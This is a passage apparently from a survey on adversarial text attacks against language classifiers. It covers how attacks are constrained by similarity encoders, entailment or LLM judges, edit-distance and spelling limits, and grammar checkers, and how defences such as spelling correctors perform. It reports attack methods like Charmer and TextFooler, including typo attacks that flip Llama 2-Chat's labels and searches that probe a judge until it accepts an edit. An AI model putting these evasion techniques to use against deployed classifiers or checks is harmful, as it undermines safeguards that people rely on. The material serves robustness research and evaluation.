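2. A second-order attack replaced at least three words with antonyms, looking for a text that still passed the similarity check.

Both attacks also used GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to reject words that were unlikely in context. The *constraint robustness curve* plots the success rate of the synonym attack against that of the antonym attack as the cut-off changes. A good check lets the synonym attack succeed at cut-offs where the antonym attack still fails, so its curve rises steeply. The summary score, ACCS, is the area $A$ under the curve divided by the highest success rates, $F$ and $S$, of the synonym and antonym attacks:

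$$\text{ACCS} = \frac{A}{F \times S}.$$

In Morris's worked example, an area of 0.105 is divided by 0.21, the product of the maximum success rates 0.7 and 0.3, to give a score of 0.5, where 1 is ideal. The table averages the ACCS results over three classifiers per dataset. It also shows how often each model scored a same-meaning pair above a different-meaning pair in ordinary tests.

| Test | USE | BERTScore |
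|---|---|---|
| ACCS, SNLI inference problems | 0.710 | 0.578 |
| ACCS, SST-2 film phrases | 0.466 | 0.367 |
| ACCS, Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 0.425 | 0.406 |
| Ranking, Quora question pairs | 0.827 | 0.764 |
| Ranking, PAWS | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| Ranking, SNLI sentences with swapped synonyms or antonyms | 0.635 | 0.710 |

USE beat BERTScore in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, but Morris's summary is too harsh in calling BERTScore "nearly ineffectual" as a constraint. The two were almost level on Rotten Tomatoes, and BERTScore did better on PAWS and the altered SNLI sentences, which look the most like attacked texts. Morris suggests that BERTScore is better at detecting changes to one or two words and USE at detecting larger ones. If that is right, the antonym attack favoured USE, because it always changed at least three words.

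Morris also found first-order examples more than twice as often as second-order ones, and took this as a sign that most published attack results are genuine errors by the classifier. This inference is doubtful because Morris counted every successful WordNet swap as meaning-preserving, whereas Chiang and Lee later found that most of PWWS's WordNet swaps used the wrong sense of the word. The two rates also come from separate attacks with different goals, so their ratio doesn't show what share of one attack's output is invalid.

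### Encoders trained on labels

One proposed fix is to train the encoder on labelled texts instead of on context. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* introduced such an encoder, SPE, which averages the embeddings from seven small classifiers trained on tasks that included sentiment, emotion and inference. "Good" and "bad" lead to different labels in a review, so training encourages the classifiers to separate them. SPE gave "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a cosine similarity of 0.63, compared with 0.90 from USE.

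The researchers ran TextFooler with each encoder and asked five people whether 100 edited texts per setting were similar in meaning to the originals. The "judged similar" columns estimate the share of all attacked texts that both flipped the label and were similar in meaning according to the judges.

| Dataset | USE: label flipped (%) | USE: flipped and judged similar (%) | SPE: label flipped (%) | SPE: flipped and judged similar (%) |
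|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4 | 20.4 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Hate-speech tweets | 69.1 | 27.0 | 65.6 | 45.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 96.4 | 41.5 | 89.0 | 61.4 |
| Yelp | 90.5 | 7.2 | 87.4 | 36.7 |

SPE found more acceptable edits on every dataset, but the judges would still have rejected between 30% and 58% of its label flips. The paper's summary says that up to 70% of the examples from existing attacks should be discarded, although its Yelp results with USE imply 92%.

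In SPE's second example, "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so tasty" have a cosine of 0.95, which the paper presents as correct. Both sentences are praise, but most people wouldn't call a film tasty. An encoder that learns from labels may treat two words as equivalent because they indicate the same label, and none of the seven tasks does much to make it encode a departure time.

The size of the improvement on other tasks is also uncertain. SPE's training data included Yelp reviews and SST-2, a sentiment dataset built from Rotten Tomatoes reviews, so it had an advantage on two of the four test sets. Its gains on the tweets are better evidence that the method transfers.

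### Encoders adjusted for negation

Cao's repair leaves the encoder as it is and changes how much each number in the embedding counts. It uses sets of three texts: an original, a paraphrase and a negation. For each position $k$ in the embedding, the program calculates how much that position adds to the paraphrase's cosine compared with the negation's. It averages this contribution over the training examples and rescales it to get $\bar{v}_k$. The weight is

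$$w_k = \frac{e^{a\bar{v}_k}}{\sum_i e^{a\bar{v}_i}},$$

where $a$ controls how strongly the method favours positions that separate paraphrases from negations.

On the sentence pairs with simple negations, the method raised average accuracy across eight encoders from 77.3% to 81.9%. In a harder test, SemAntoNeg, which combines negations with antonyms, the encoder must pick the true paraphrase from three candidates. Weights learned from the simple negations raised accuracy on this test only from 58.6% to 61.0%, while training on 200 SemAntoNeg examples raised it to 73.7%. The method thus works best on the kind of negation it was trained on. It also slightly reduced agreement with human similarity ratings. Cao did not test swapped roles or changed numbers.

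Ralev and colleagues retrained four encoders on sentences with added negations, swapped roles and reversed spatial relations. The retrained models gave lower scores to negations and spatial reversals, but still didn't clearly separate sentences with swapped roles from the originals. They also became worse at finding relevant documents, by 8% to 9% for three small models and 40% for a larger one. An attack's meaning check doesn't search for documents, so that loss might be acceptable. But an encoder that represents topic less well might also reject more true paraphrases.

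The team's other approach compares the texts token by token. A simple version matches each token with its closest counterpart, much as BERTScore's recall does, and it gave near-perfect scores to sentences whose meaning had changed. A small neural network that took the whole grid of token similarities as input did much better. However, it was trained and tested on sentences from the same synthetic collection, so it may do worse on other texts, as Frias's fitted rule did.

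### Entailment tests and language-model judges

An entailment model can replace the similarity score. The program then accepts an edit only if the original and the edited text imply each other. "A man is playing a guitar" implies "A man is playing an instrument", but the reverse isn't true, so the program would reject replacing the first sentence with the less detailed second one. A true paraphrase should pass even if it shares few words with the original.

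The evidence for entailment models is mixed. In the *Sentence Smith* study, two people checked 200 of the altered sentences that the entailment filter had kept, and each judged that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of those from either collection. This is some evidence that confident verdicts of contradiction are reliable, but the program was designed to change the meaning of every sentence, so a high figure was likely anyway. The study also didn't test whether the filter would approve bad edits in an attack.

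Frias replaced the cosine check with an entailment model. It ranked faithful rewrites above altered instructions 83.1% of the time on one set of texts, but only 53.3% of the time on the separately written set, with a confidence interval of 36% to 71%. Frias doesn't say whether the test covered entailment in both directions. One likely cause of errors is that the standard training sets contain few sentences where negation matters, so a model can do well on them while largely ignoring it. Entailment also concerns facts more than tone, so a model may accept "stingy" as a replacement for "thrifty".

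A large language model can also judge whether two texts mean the same thing. Frias suggests using such a judge only for kinds of change that it has been shown to catch, but did not test one. The *Sentence Smith* paper cites a 2024 benchmark on which language models struggled with negation, but that result is weak evidence about 2026 models. A fair test would use reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, written by several people, and would include changed times and swapped names.

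The wording of the question may affect a machine judge's verdict, as it does a human rater's. A judge that does well on a fixed test may also do worse during an attack, where the attacking program keeps trying new edits until the judge accepts one.

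## Limits on spelling and on the number of edits

Many attacks also limit how much of a text may change, regardless of how the change affects its meaning. A program can enforce these *lexical limits* without an encoder. They include a maximum share of changed words, a maximum number of changed characters, and a ban on new misspellings.

### Counting words

In their 2021 comparison of defences, Li and colleagues compute the share of changed words in a text of $L$ words as

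$$\rho = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbb{1}[w_i \neq w'_i],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if word $i$ has changed and 0 if it hasn't. The maximum varies widely. In the settings that Morris and colleagues list for TextAttack, GeneticAttack may change 20% of the words, BERT-Attack 40% and Kuleshov's attack 50%. Li and colleagues point out that most attacks set no maximum, and that some change every word in a sentence if that is what it takes.

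The formula compares texts position by position, so it can overcount changes when an edit adds or removes a word. Adding "not" to "The train was late again" gives "The train was not late again", but every word after "was" counts as changed because "late" and "again" have each moved one place. Roth and colleagues distinguish this position-by-position count, the Hamming distance, from the Levenshtein distance, which also allows insertions and deletions. The word-level Levenshtein distance between the two sentences is 1.

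### Counting characters

Most papers apply *Levenshtein distance*, or edit distance, to characters. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into the other. To compute it for strings $a$ and $b$, a program fills in a grid where $D(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ characters of $a$ and the first $j$ of $b$. It starts with $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$, then applies

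$$D(i,j) = \min\{D(i-1,j)+1,\; D(i,j-1)+1,\; D(i-1,j-1)+c\},$$

where $c$ is 0 if the two current characters match and 1 if they differ. The three options are to delete a character, insert one, or keep or replace one. For "late" and the typo "laet", the grid is as follows.

| | – | l | a | e | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **–** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **l** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **a** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
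| **t** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **e** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The bottom right cell gives the distance, 2. Swapping two neighbouring letters therefore costs two edits, although a typist would call it one slip.

The number of edits is a poor measure of how much they change the meaning. The table below also gives a character score from *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), which is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text.

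| Edit | Words changed | Character edits | Character score | New misspellings | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The train is now late" → "The train is not late" | 20% | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | Reversed |
| "Staff gave no help" → "Staff gave no assistance" | 25% | 10 | 0.58 | 0 | Kept |
| "The train was late again" → "The train was laet again" | 20% | 2 | 0.92 | 1 | Recoverable |

An attack that allowed 20% of words, two character edits and no new misspellings would accept only the edit that reverses the meaning.

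A fixed maximum is also much looser for short texts. TextAttack's version of DeepWordBug allows 30 character edits, whatever the length. "The train was late again" has 24 characters, so the limit alone would permit any replacement of up to 30 characters, including "The staff were really helpful". (DeepWordBug makes small edits to single words, so it wouldn't produce that sentence.)

Even a very low limit on edits leaves an attacker many options. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, give an upper bound on the number of texts one edit away. For the passenger's 104-character post and an alphabet of 95 characters, the bound is 96 × 209, or about 20,000. Their attack, Charmer, searches for the most damaging of these edits and repeats the search if necessary. Against BERT, it flipped the label of 98.5% of news items with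 an average of 3.7 character edits, while TextFooler succeeded on 79.0% with an average of 53.2. On short film reviews, Charmer succeeded every time with an average of 1.5 edits. Charmer can turn one real word into another, so in some cases the classifier's new label may have been correct.

Definitions of robustness have the same problem, because a small edit can change a text's correct label. Abad Rocamora and colleagues call a classifier *k-robust* at a text if it gives the same label to every text within $k$ character edits. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) aims to verify that a classifier keeps the correct label for all of these texts. But a classifier that is 1-robust at "The train is now late" must give "The train is not late" the same label, which is a mistake if the task is to find complaints. The guarantee is useful only where every text within $k$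 edits has the same correct label.

### How a spelling checker works

A spelling checker works in up to three steps.

1. It splits the text into words and flags any that are missing from its dictionary.
2. It looks for dictionary words a short edit distance away. For "laet", "last" and "let" are one edit away and "late" is two.
3. It chooses a correction by distance, word frequency, context or a combination of these.

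A spelling checker that ignores context could easily change "was laet again" to "was last again" instead of "was late again". *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) compared two free checkers, Hunspell and After the Deadline, and found After the Deadline much more reliable because it uses context. *BERT-Defense* (2021) scores candidate corrections with a modified edit distance, adjusts the scores with BERT's predictions from the surrounding words, and uses a second language model to choose between the resulting sentences.

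A constraint needs only the first step, because it only has to check whether the edit introduced a misspelling. Context can help with detection too. The detector in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) flags words that are rare or unknown, words that a small language model rates as improbable, and words that a larger model's tokenizer splits into unusually many pieces.

### Charging only for new errors

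Posts often contain typos before anyone attacks them. A constraint that allowed no misspellings in the edited text would reject every edit to such a post unless the edit also corrected the typos. The constraint should therefore count only the errors that the attack introduces.

Comparing the total number of errors before and after isn't enough. Suppose an attack turns "Trian late agian" into "Train layte agian". Both versions contain two misspellings, but the attack has repaired one and added another. A better count compares the misspellings one by one. With $D$ for the dictionary and $n_x(w)$ for the number of times the string $w$ occurs in text $x$, it is

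$$E(x,x') = \sum_{w \notin D} \max\{0,\; n_{x'}(w) - n_x(w)\}.$$

In this example only "layte" is new, so $E = 1$ and a ban on new misspellings blocks the edit. The formula would also count a second "agian", but not if the attack corrects the first one and makes the same mistake elsewhere. Detecting this swap requires matching up the words of the two texts.

### Hard cases

These invented edits show how plain dictionary lookup can differ from a reader's judgement.

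| Edit | Dictionary lookup | A reader's view |
|---|---|---|
| "from Reading" → "form Reading" | Passes | A typo |
| "late again" → "late a gain" | Passes | A typo |
| "so late" → "sooo late" | Blocks | Emphasis |
| "nothing" → "nowt" | Blocks unless it lists dialect words | Normal in northern England |
| "labour" → "labor" | Blocks with a British dictionary | Correct in American English |
| "#NorthlineWatch" → "#NorthlineWacth" | Unknown both before and after | A different hashtag |
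| "thanks" → "merci" | Blocks with an English dictionary | A correctly spelt French word |
| One letter replaced with a look-alike from another alphabet | Usually blocks | Often invisible |

Typos that form real words are the most serious weakness of a ban on misspellings, because they can change the meaning, as when "now" becomes "not". *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which uses a classifier's gradients to choose which characters to change, followed the opposite rule. It could change a word only into a string missing from the vocabulary, and the paper's stated reason is that real words are more likely to change the meaning. Roth and colleagues instead explain the rule as a way to make word-level classifiers treat the new string as unknown, but the classifier attacked under this rule reads individual characters. An attack that combined this rule with a ban on misspellings,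 using the same word list for both, could not change any word.

Spelling checks wrongly reject some slang and dialect. In their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) find no agreed definition of a misspelling. Sociolinguists prefer the term "spelling variation" because "misspelling" implies a mistake, whereas people also vary their spelling to express group identity, represent a dialect or avoid censorship. A word list built from real posts would accept more of these forms but would also contain common typos.

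The new-error count ignores unknown strings that were already in the original, so names and hashtags don't add to it if the attack leaves them alone. If the attack changes "#NorthlineWatch" to "#NorthlineWacth", each version contains one unknown string, so a check that compares totals would allow the edit. The formula above counts the misspelled hashtag as an error because it is new. It would also count a correctly spelled name that the attack adds, if the name isn't in the dictionary.

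Adding dictionaries for other languages allows "merci" to pass a spelling check, but it also allows more typos to pass because they match words in those languages. For example, "lato" is a typo for "late" and the Italian word for "side". The number of edits can also depend on how a program divides up the writing system. Korean groups letters into syllable blocks, so changing two letters in one block counts as one edit if the program compares blocks and two if it compares letters.

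Letters from different alphabets can look the same on screen but have different codes. Roth and colleagues note that swapping such letters is either almost indistinguishable or very obvious, depending on the font. A dictionary check normally flags the altered word because it compares codes. If the software first converts look-alikes to a standard form, the check accepts the word and the edit is no longer visible in the text, so a paper needs to state whether the conversion or the check comes first. *BERT-Defense* assigns visually similar replacements a smaller edit distance, which helps it recover the intended word.

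### When to allow misspellings

The main argument for allowing misspellings is that readers can usually work out what the writer meant. In one example from *HotFlip*, a news item describes Soweto marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". Changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether people could still classify such texts by having crowd workers label 600 news items, 150 from each of four topics. The classifier had originally labelled all 600 correctly, but it mislabelled 300 of them after the attack edited them. At least three workers labelled each item, and their median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean texts and 85.71% on the edited ones.

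That is good evidence that the edits seldom changed the gold label. Ebrahimi and colleagues also conclude that the edits rarely changed the meaning, but a labelling task can't establish this. Topic is probably easier to recover than sentiment, which can depend on a single word. Pruthi and colleagues did a smaller check on film reviews and found the sentiment intact in 48 of 50 misspelt reviews and 49 of 50 unchanged ones. Their attack couldn't change the first or last letter of a word, or any word of fewer than four letters, so it couldn't turn "now" into "not".

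However, visible errors may arouse suspicion, as typing errors did among Tonni and colleagues' readers. Whether to allow them should therefore depend on the attack setting. A company testing whether hurried typing sends complaints to the wrong queue has to allow typos, but one testing whether careful rewording does so should ban them.

Roth and colleagues describe another option, which allows misspellings but counts an attack as successful only if the model still makes an error after a spelling corrector has processed the edited text. If $C$ is the corrector and $y$ the correct label, the requirement is $F(C(x')) \neq y$.

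### Correcting the spelling before classification

A company can permanently put a spelling corrector in front of its classifier. The survey *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) says correction generally improves classification even without an attack, though it can introduce new errors.

Pruthi and colleagues built a corrector for this purpose. For each word, it takes the first letter, the last letter and an unordered set of the letters between them, and predicts the intended word from these and the rest of the sentence. Swapping two inner letters therefore doesn't change its input. Because its vocabulary was limited to 10,000 words, the researchers tried three ways of handling words it didn't recognise: passing them on unchanged, sending them to a backup corrector with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, or replacing them with the neutral word "a".

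They attacked a BERT classifier of film reviews with added, dropped, swapped and mistyped letters. The table shows the classifier's accuracy and each corrector's error rate in a separate test on misspelt reviews.

| Defence | No attack (%) | One edit (%) | Two edits (%) | Word errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 | – |
| Training on attacked texts | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 | – |
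| After the Deadline | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 | 11.2 |
| New corrector, unknown words unchanged | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 | 10.2 |
| New corrector, backup for unknown words | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 6.9 |
| New corrector, unknown words become "a" | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 10.6 |

A single edit cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. The best corrector brought it back to 75.0%, although another version made fewer word errors. Pruthi and colleagues explain the difference by *sensitivity*, the number of distinct inputs that reach the classifier divided by the number of misspellings tried. For classifiers that process characters or pieces of words, sensitivity was 30.3% when the corrector left unknown words unchanged, 14.7% when it passed them to a backup corrector, and 11.3% when it replaced them with "a". Although "a" is often the wrong correction, using it gives the attacker fewer distinct inputs to try.

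The corrector can also damage texts that nobody has attacked. In a second task, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, BERT's accuracy on clean texts fell from 89.0% to 84.0% because the corrector changed some correctly spelt names. Leaving unknown words unchanged avoided this loss and still kept accuracy at 84.5% after one edit, compared with 60.0% for BERT alone. This test used only 200 examples.

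Later work found that correctors protect a classifier mainly against attacks that are restricted in which words and characters they may change. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer against Pruthi and colleagues' corrector and against *Robust Encodings* (2020), a defence that groups words into clusters and trains the classifier on the clusters. They ran it first with five such restrictions from the earlier studies, then without them.

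| Defence | Accuracy without attack (%) | Attack success with restrictions (%) | Attack success without restrictions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 96.7 | 100 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' corrector | 88.5 | 70.3 | 100 |
| *Robust Encodings* | 83.9 | 0.96 | 100 |

Lifting one restriction raised the attack success rate against *Robust Encodings* from 0.96% to 98.09%. Real attackers have no reason to follow these restrictions, so the 0.96% figure is falsely reassuring. The 100% figure also calls for caution, because the restrictions help keep each word recognisable. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that a sentence can keep its overall meaning even if one word is lost. They report average USE similarities of about 0.9 for the unrestricted edits, but USE can score edits that reverse the meaning just as high.

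Training on attacked texts worked better in the Charmer experiments than in those of Pruthi and colleagues. Training BERT on Charmer's edits cut the success rate of a one-character attack on film reviews from 64.0% to 20.3%. It also lowered accuracy on clean reviews from 92.4% to 87.2%, and TextFooler's word swaps still succeeded about 95% of the time.

Typos can also cause errors in large language models. A faster version of Charmer flipped 95.5% of the film-review labels given by the 2023 model Llama 2-Chat 7B, with an average of 2.6 edits. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* tested a spelling corrector with four open-weight models, using maths problems and yes-or-no questions in which letters had been randomly swapped. The corrector replaced each flagged word with the most frequent dictionary word within two edits, and restored 67.0% of the corrupted words. An attacker who can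 try many typos would look for ones that the corrector fails to fix.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that detects typos without correcting them. A small classifier checks the language model's internal activity for signs of a typo, and the system prompts the model to reason step by step only if the classifier finds any. This avoids long answers to clean texts, but an attacker could look for typos that the classifier misses.

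## Automated grammar checks

A replacement word can be correctly spelt and close in meaning but still make the sentence ungrammatical, as in "want to knew". Many attacks therefore use a grammar checker, most often LanguageTool.

### How LanguageTool finds errors

LanguageTool splits a text into sentences and words, tags each word with its part of speech, and compares the result with thousands of patterns written by hand. LanguageTool's *development overview* stresses that the patterns describe errors, not correct sentences. One of its example patterns flags "bed" or "bat" before "English" or "attitude", since the writer probably meant "bad". Patterns can also refer to parts of speech and list exceptions. A rule against "a" before a plural noun, for instance, needs an exception for "a sports car". The rules can't find a mistake that nobody has written a pattern for.

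LanguageTool can also use statistics to detect errors in words that people often confuse. LanguageTool's *Finding errors using n-gram data* gives the example "This is there last chance to escape". The program compares the probabilities of three-word sequences containing "there", such as "is there last", with those of the same sequences containing "their". If "their" is more probable, it reports an error. The data take up about 8 GB and are not part of the normal download. TextAttack's code starts LanguageTool with only a language setting, so attacks probably run without these statistics unless the researcher adds them. According to LanguageTool's *AI Grammar Checker*, the company now uses machine learning alongside its rules, so a current version may not reproduce error counts from 2020.

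### Counting errors before and after

Let $L(x)$ be the number of problems that LanguageTool reports in a text $x$. The constraint in TextAttack accepts an edited text $x'$ if

$$L(x') - L(x) \le t,$$

where the allowance $t$ is 0 by default. $L$ counts every problem reported, whatever its type. If a passenger writes "They never want to know about a delay", the count is 0. Changing "know" to "knew" raises it to 1, so the program rejects the edit.

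As with misspellings, comparing totals lets an edit remove one error and add another. In this invented example, LanguageTool flags each mistake once.

| Text | Error | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "He want a refund" (original) | "He want" | 1 |
| "He wants a refund" | None | 0 |
| "He wants a refunds" | "a refunds" | 1 |

By default, TextAttack compares each candidate with the original text, so the final version passes. Comparing each candidate with the previous version would block the second edit, because it raises the number of errors from 0 to 1. When no new errors are allowed, comparing with the previous version is stricter in this example, whereas for sentence similarity it is usually looser.

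The remedy is similar too, except that the program counts new errors for each LanguageTool rule instead of for each misspelt word. In the example, the agreement error disappears and an article error appears, so the check counts one new error and rejects the edit. This count still misses an edit that fixes one error and adds another of the same type. For example, "A trains was late and I want a refund" could become "A train was late and I want a refunds", with one article error in each version. To catch this, the program has to match up the words of the two texts and treat an error as old only if the same rule flags the same place. This stricter comparison can also cause false rejections, because an edit near an old mistake may make a different rule flag it.

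The 2026 attack LBA treats new errors more leniently. Guo and colleagues give a candidate a grammar score of 0 if it has more errors than the current version and 1 otherwise. A candidate that scores 0 can still be chosen if it does well enough on LBA's other measures. It then becomes the new reference, so its errors no longer count against later candidates.

### The errors that word swaps make

Morris and colleagues ran LanguageTool on 3,115 texts that TextFooler and GeneticAttack had edited. It found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals. The two shares are not directly comparable, because GeneticAttack edited only long IMDB film reviews, while TextFooler also edited Yelp reviews and short film reviews. TextFooler's rate was 28.3% on short film reviews, 52.8% on IMDB and 61.2% on Yelp. Longer texts give an attack more words to change,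 and so more chances to introduce errors.

Some errors were very rare in the originals but common after the attacks.

| Error | Originals | Edited texts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb form after "can't", "did" and similar words | 25 | 328 | "i can't compares friday after next to them" |
| "A" before a plural | 20 | 294 | "a grates, lanky flick" |
| Wrong verb form after "to" | 2 | 123 | "they don't really want to knew" |
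| Pronoun followed by an "-ing" form | 3 | 112 | "while we wanting macdowell's character" |
| "They" with a singular verb | 7 | 78 | "they does a ok operating" |

These errors occur because an English word often determines the form of its neighbour, but the program swaps one word at a time. For example, "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick". Even if the program detected the problem, it couldn't delete the "a", because TextAttack's versions of these attacks never change stop words. Strict similarity cut-offs make such errors more likely, because they favour other forms of the same word, such as "knew" for "know", over true synonyms.

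Morris and colleagues report that the share of texts with new errors fell to 0% under TFAdjusted, their stricter version of TextFooler. This result was guaranteed because LanguageTool both filtered the texts and counted the errors. TFAdjusted can still introduce any error that LanguageTool misses, although Morris and colleagues conclude that it can't introduce grammatical errors. Chiang and Lee later showed that LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms. Morris and colleagues also describe showing a human judge the original and altered texts and asking whether the changes introduced errors. They prefer automatic checks because grammar follows rules, but the missed verb forms are a good reason to ask people as well.

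### Weaker substitutes

Many attacks use a simpler test instead of a grammar checker, or alongside one. Each edit below should pass the test beside it. All the edits are invented except "want to knew".

| Test | Edit | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same part of speech | "want to know" → "want to knew" | Both are verbs, but "to" needs the base form |
| Same part of speech and inflection | "The guard made us wait" → "The guard forced us wait" | Both are past-tense verbs, but "forced" needs "to" |
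| Word is probable after the preceding words | "The staff seemed helpful" → "The staff provided helpful" | The error shows only at the next word |
| Whole text is at least as probable as before | "My dilatory train leaves at nine" → "My late train leave at nine" | A commoner adjective may make up for the wrong verb form |

A part-of-speech check uses a program called a tagger to label the old and new words, then compares the labels. The result depends on how detailed the labels are. According to Morris and colleagues, TextAttack's version of BAE uses coarse labels and also lets nouns replace verbs. It could therefore turn "We missed the connection" into "We loss the connection". *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) used a tagger with finer labels to examine successful attacks that changed a single word. In the task where labels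 changed least, 58% of the edited texts kept all their labels. The paper suggests from this that adversarial texts often stay grammatical, but an ungrammatical edit such as "forced us wait" also keeps all its labels.

Matching inflection means that a plural noun can replace only a plural noun, and a past-tense verb only a past-tense verb. This would prevent most of the errors in Morris and colleagues' table. It doesn't cover the patterns that individual words require, such as "forced us *to* wait", or the choice between "a" and "an". For example, "a late arrival" could become "a overdue arrival", since both words are adjectives.

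A word's probability under a language model can indicate how well it fits its context. The GPT-2 check in TextAttack uses only the words before the replacement, so it can't detect that "provided" clashes with the later word "helpful". TextAttack's version of GeneticAttack takes the eight nearest neighbours of a word and keeps the four that a language model ranks highest, even if all eight are bad.

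Other attacks score the whole text by *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds the words predictable. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

This covers the words after the replacement, but it averages over the text, so an improvement in one place can hide an error in another. Perplexity also depends on how common the words are, so replacing a rare word with a common one may lower it without changing the grammar.

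*Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) exploits this weakness in Scribendi, a perplexity-based measure of whether a correction has improved a sentence. The paper's program doesn't look for grammatical errors; it hides one word at a time and uses BERT to generate 64 replacements. It returns the first sentence it finds with lower perplexity, a Scribendi score of 1 and surface similarity above 0.8.

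TextAttack also offers a check that uses a classifier trained on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not. The edited text must have about as many acceptable sentences as the original. The check misses further damage to a sentence that was already unacceptable, because the number of acceptable sentences doesn't change.

### Nonsense, reversals and untidy text

A grammar check can't replace a check on meaning, even if it detects every grammatical error. It should accept "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which is grammatical but makes no sense as a description of a film. It should also accept a change from "The train is now late" to "The train is not late", which reverses the meaning, because both sentences are grammatical.

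Morris and colleagues note that LanguageTool has difficulty with the short film reviews in their study, which were in lower case and already split into tokens. Many rules still work because LanguageTool's patterns ignore capital letters by default, but it may flag a lower-case surname as a misspelling or a space before a comma as a punctuation error. These false alarms usually appear in both the original and the altered text, so they cancel out when the error counts are compared. But if the attack replaces a flagged surname with a dictionary word, the count falls by one, which can hide a real error that the attack introduces. The 28.3% error rate on short film reviews may therefore be too low.

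A grammar check is safer when run on the text as its author typed it. TextAttack keeps that text during an attack, partly because earlier programs that worked on separate tokens made edits such as changing "aren't" to "aren'too". Keeping the original text doesn't help if the dataset contains only lower-case text already split into tokens.

Comparing errors in the original and edited versions of an informal post, such as "train late again no staff no info", keeps the existing errors from blocking every edit, but the check may still treat ordinary speech as a mistake. For example, "we was stuck" is normal in several English dialects, but a rule for standard English would count changing "we were stuck" to "we was stuck" as a new error. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite claims in a conversational style while keeping the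 facts. An error count could reject some of these rewrites even when the meaning is intact.

Some tests need ungrammatical edits. Morpheus, another attack in TextAttack, changes only the inflection of words. A rail company could use it to test whether complaints from people still learning English reach the right queue. A grammar check would block many of the edits this test requires.

### Why removing the check changed so little

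In the 2020 ablation, removing the grammar check raised TFAdjusted's success rate by only 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points, although on SNLI that was a relative increase of a quarter. The strict similarity limits remained in place and already excluded most replacements. The rest included many wrong word forms, which LanguageTool often misses, so the check had few errors left that it could detect and block.

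An attack's success rate is a poor measure of what a grammar check does. For example, an attack without the check might flip the labels of 12 texts out of 100 but make four of those 12 ungrammatical. If the attack with the check finds grammatical replacements that still flip the labels of three of those four, the success rate falls only from 12% to 11%, even though the check has removed all four ungrammatical results.

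The grammar check rejects more texts when the similarity limits are looser, since half of TextFooler's texts contained new errors. The ablation didn't test the check with TextFooler's original limits, so its effect on attack success under those limits is unknown. Before removing the check because of the 2020 result, a researcher should confirm that the other limits are as strict as TFAdjusted's.

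### When a language model writes the edit

A language model that rewrites a whole sentence can change the article and the verb along with the noun, so it should make few of the grammatical errors that word swaps cause. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025), rewrites by a language model had lower perplexity than the original questions, and added typos raised it. One of the prompts asked the model to make the question ambiguous and unclear to answer, and an upper limit on perplexity would let many such rewrites through. Low perplexity therefore does not show that a rewrite has kept its meaning.

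The 2025 attack *Q-FAKER* also generates its texts with a language model. In its paper's examples, older attacks produce awkward or ungrammatical sentences, while *Q-FAKER*'s output stays fluent. This difference is plausible, but a few examples chosen by the attack's designers are weak evidence for it.

Some newer attacks still swap single words. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for small groups of words that keep a classifier's prediction from changing, then replaces them with neighbours from the counter-fitted word vectors that TextFooler uses. The search limits the share of changed words and favours sentences similar to the original, but it has no grammar check. The word forms that caused problems in 2020 are still likely candidates.

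In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) directly tested error counting on more recent edits. They trained a language model to suggest edits that make arguments more appropriate, and needed to check that each edit left its sentence at least as fluent as before. They compared several checks on 3,665 edits, including one that approved an edit if LanguageTool's error count did not rise.

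| Check | Approved edits that were fluent (%) | Fluent edits approved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LanguageTool count | 44.2 | 94.8 |
| Error detector with a correction model | 56.3 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.5 | 90.6 |
| ModernBERT trained for this task | 88.0 | 79.6 |

The LanguageTool count rarely blocked a good edit, but more than half of the edits it approved were bad. These figures and its overall accuracy of 53.5% imply that it approved about 71% of the edits that harmed fluency, which is a high rate given that nobody was searching for edits that would pass.

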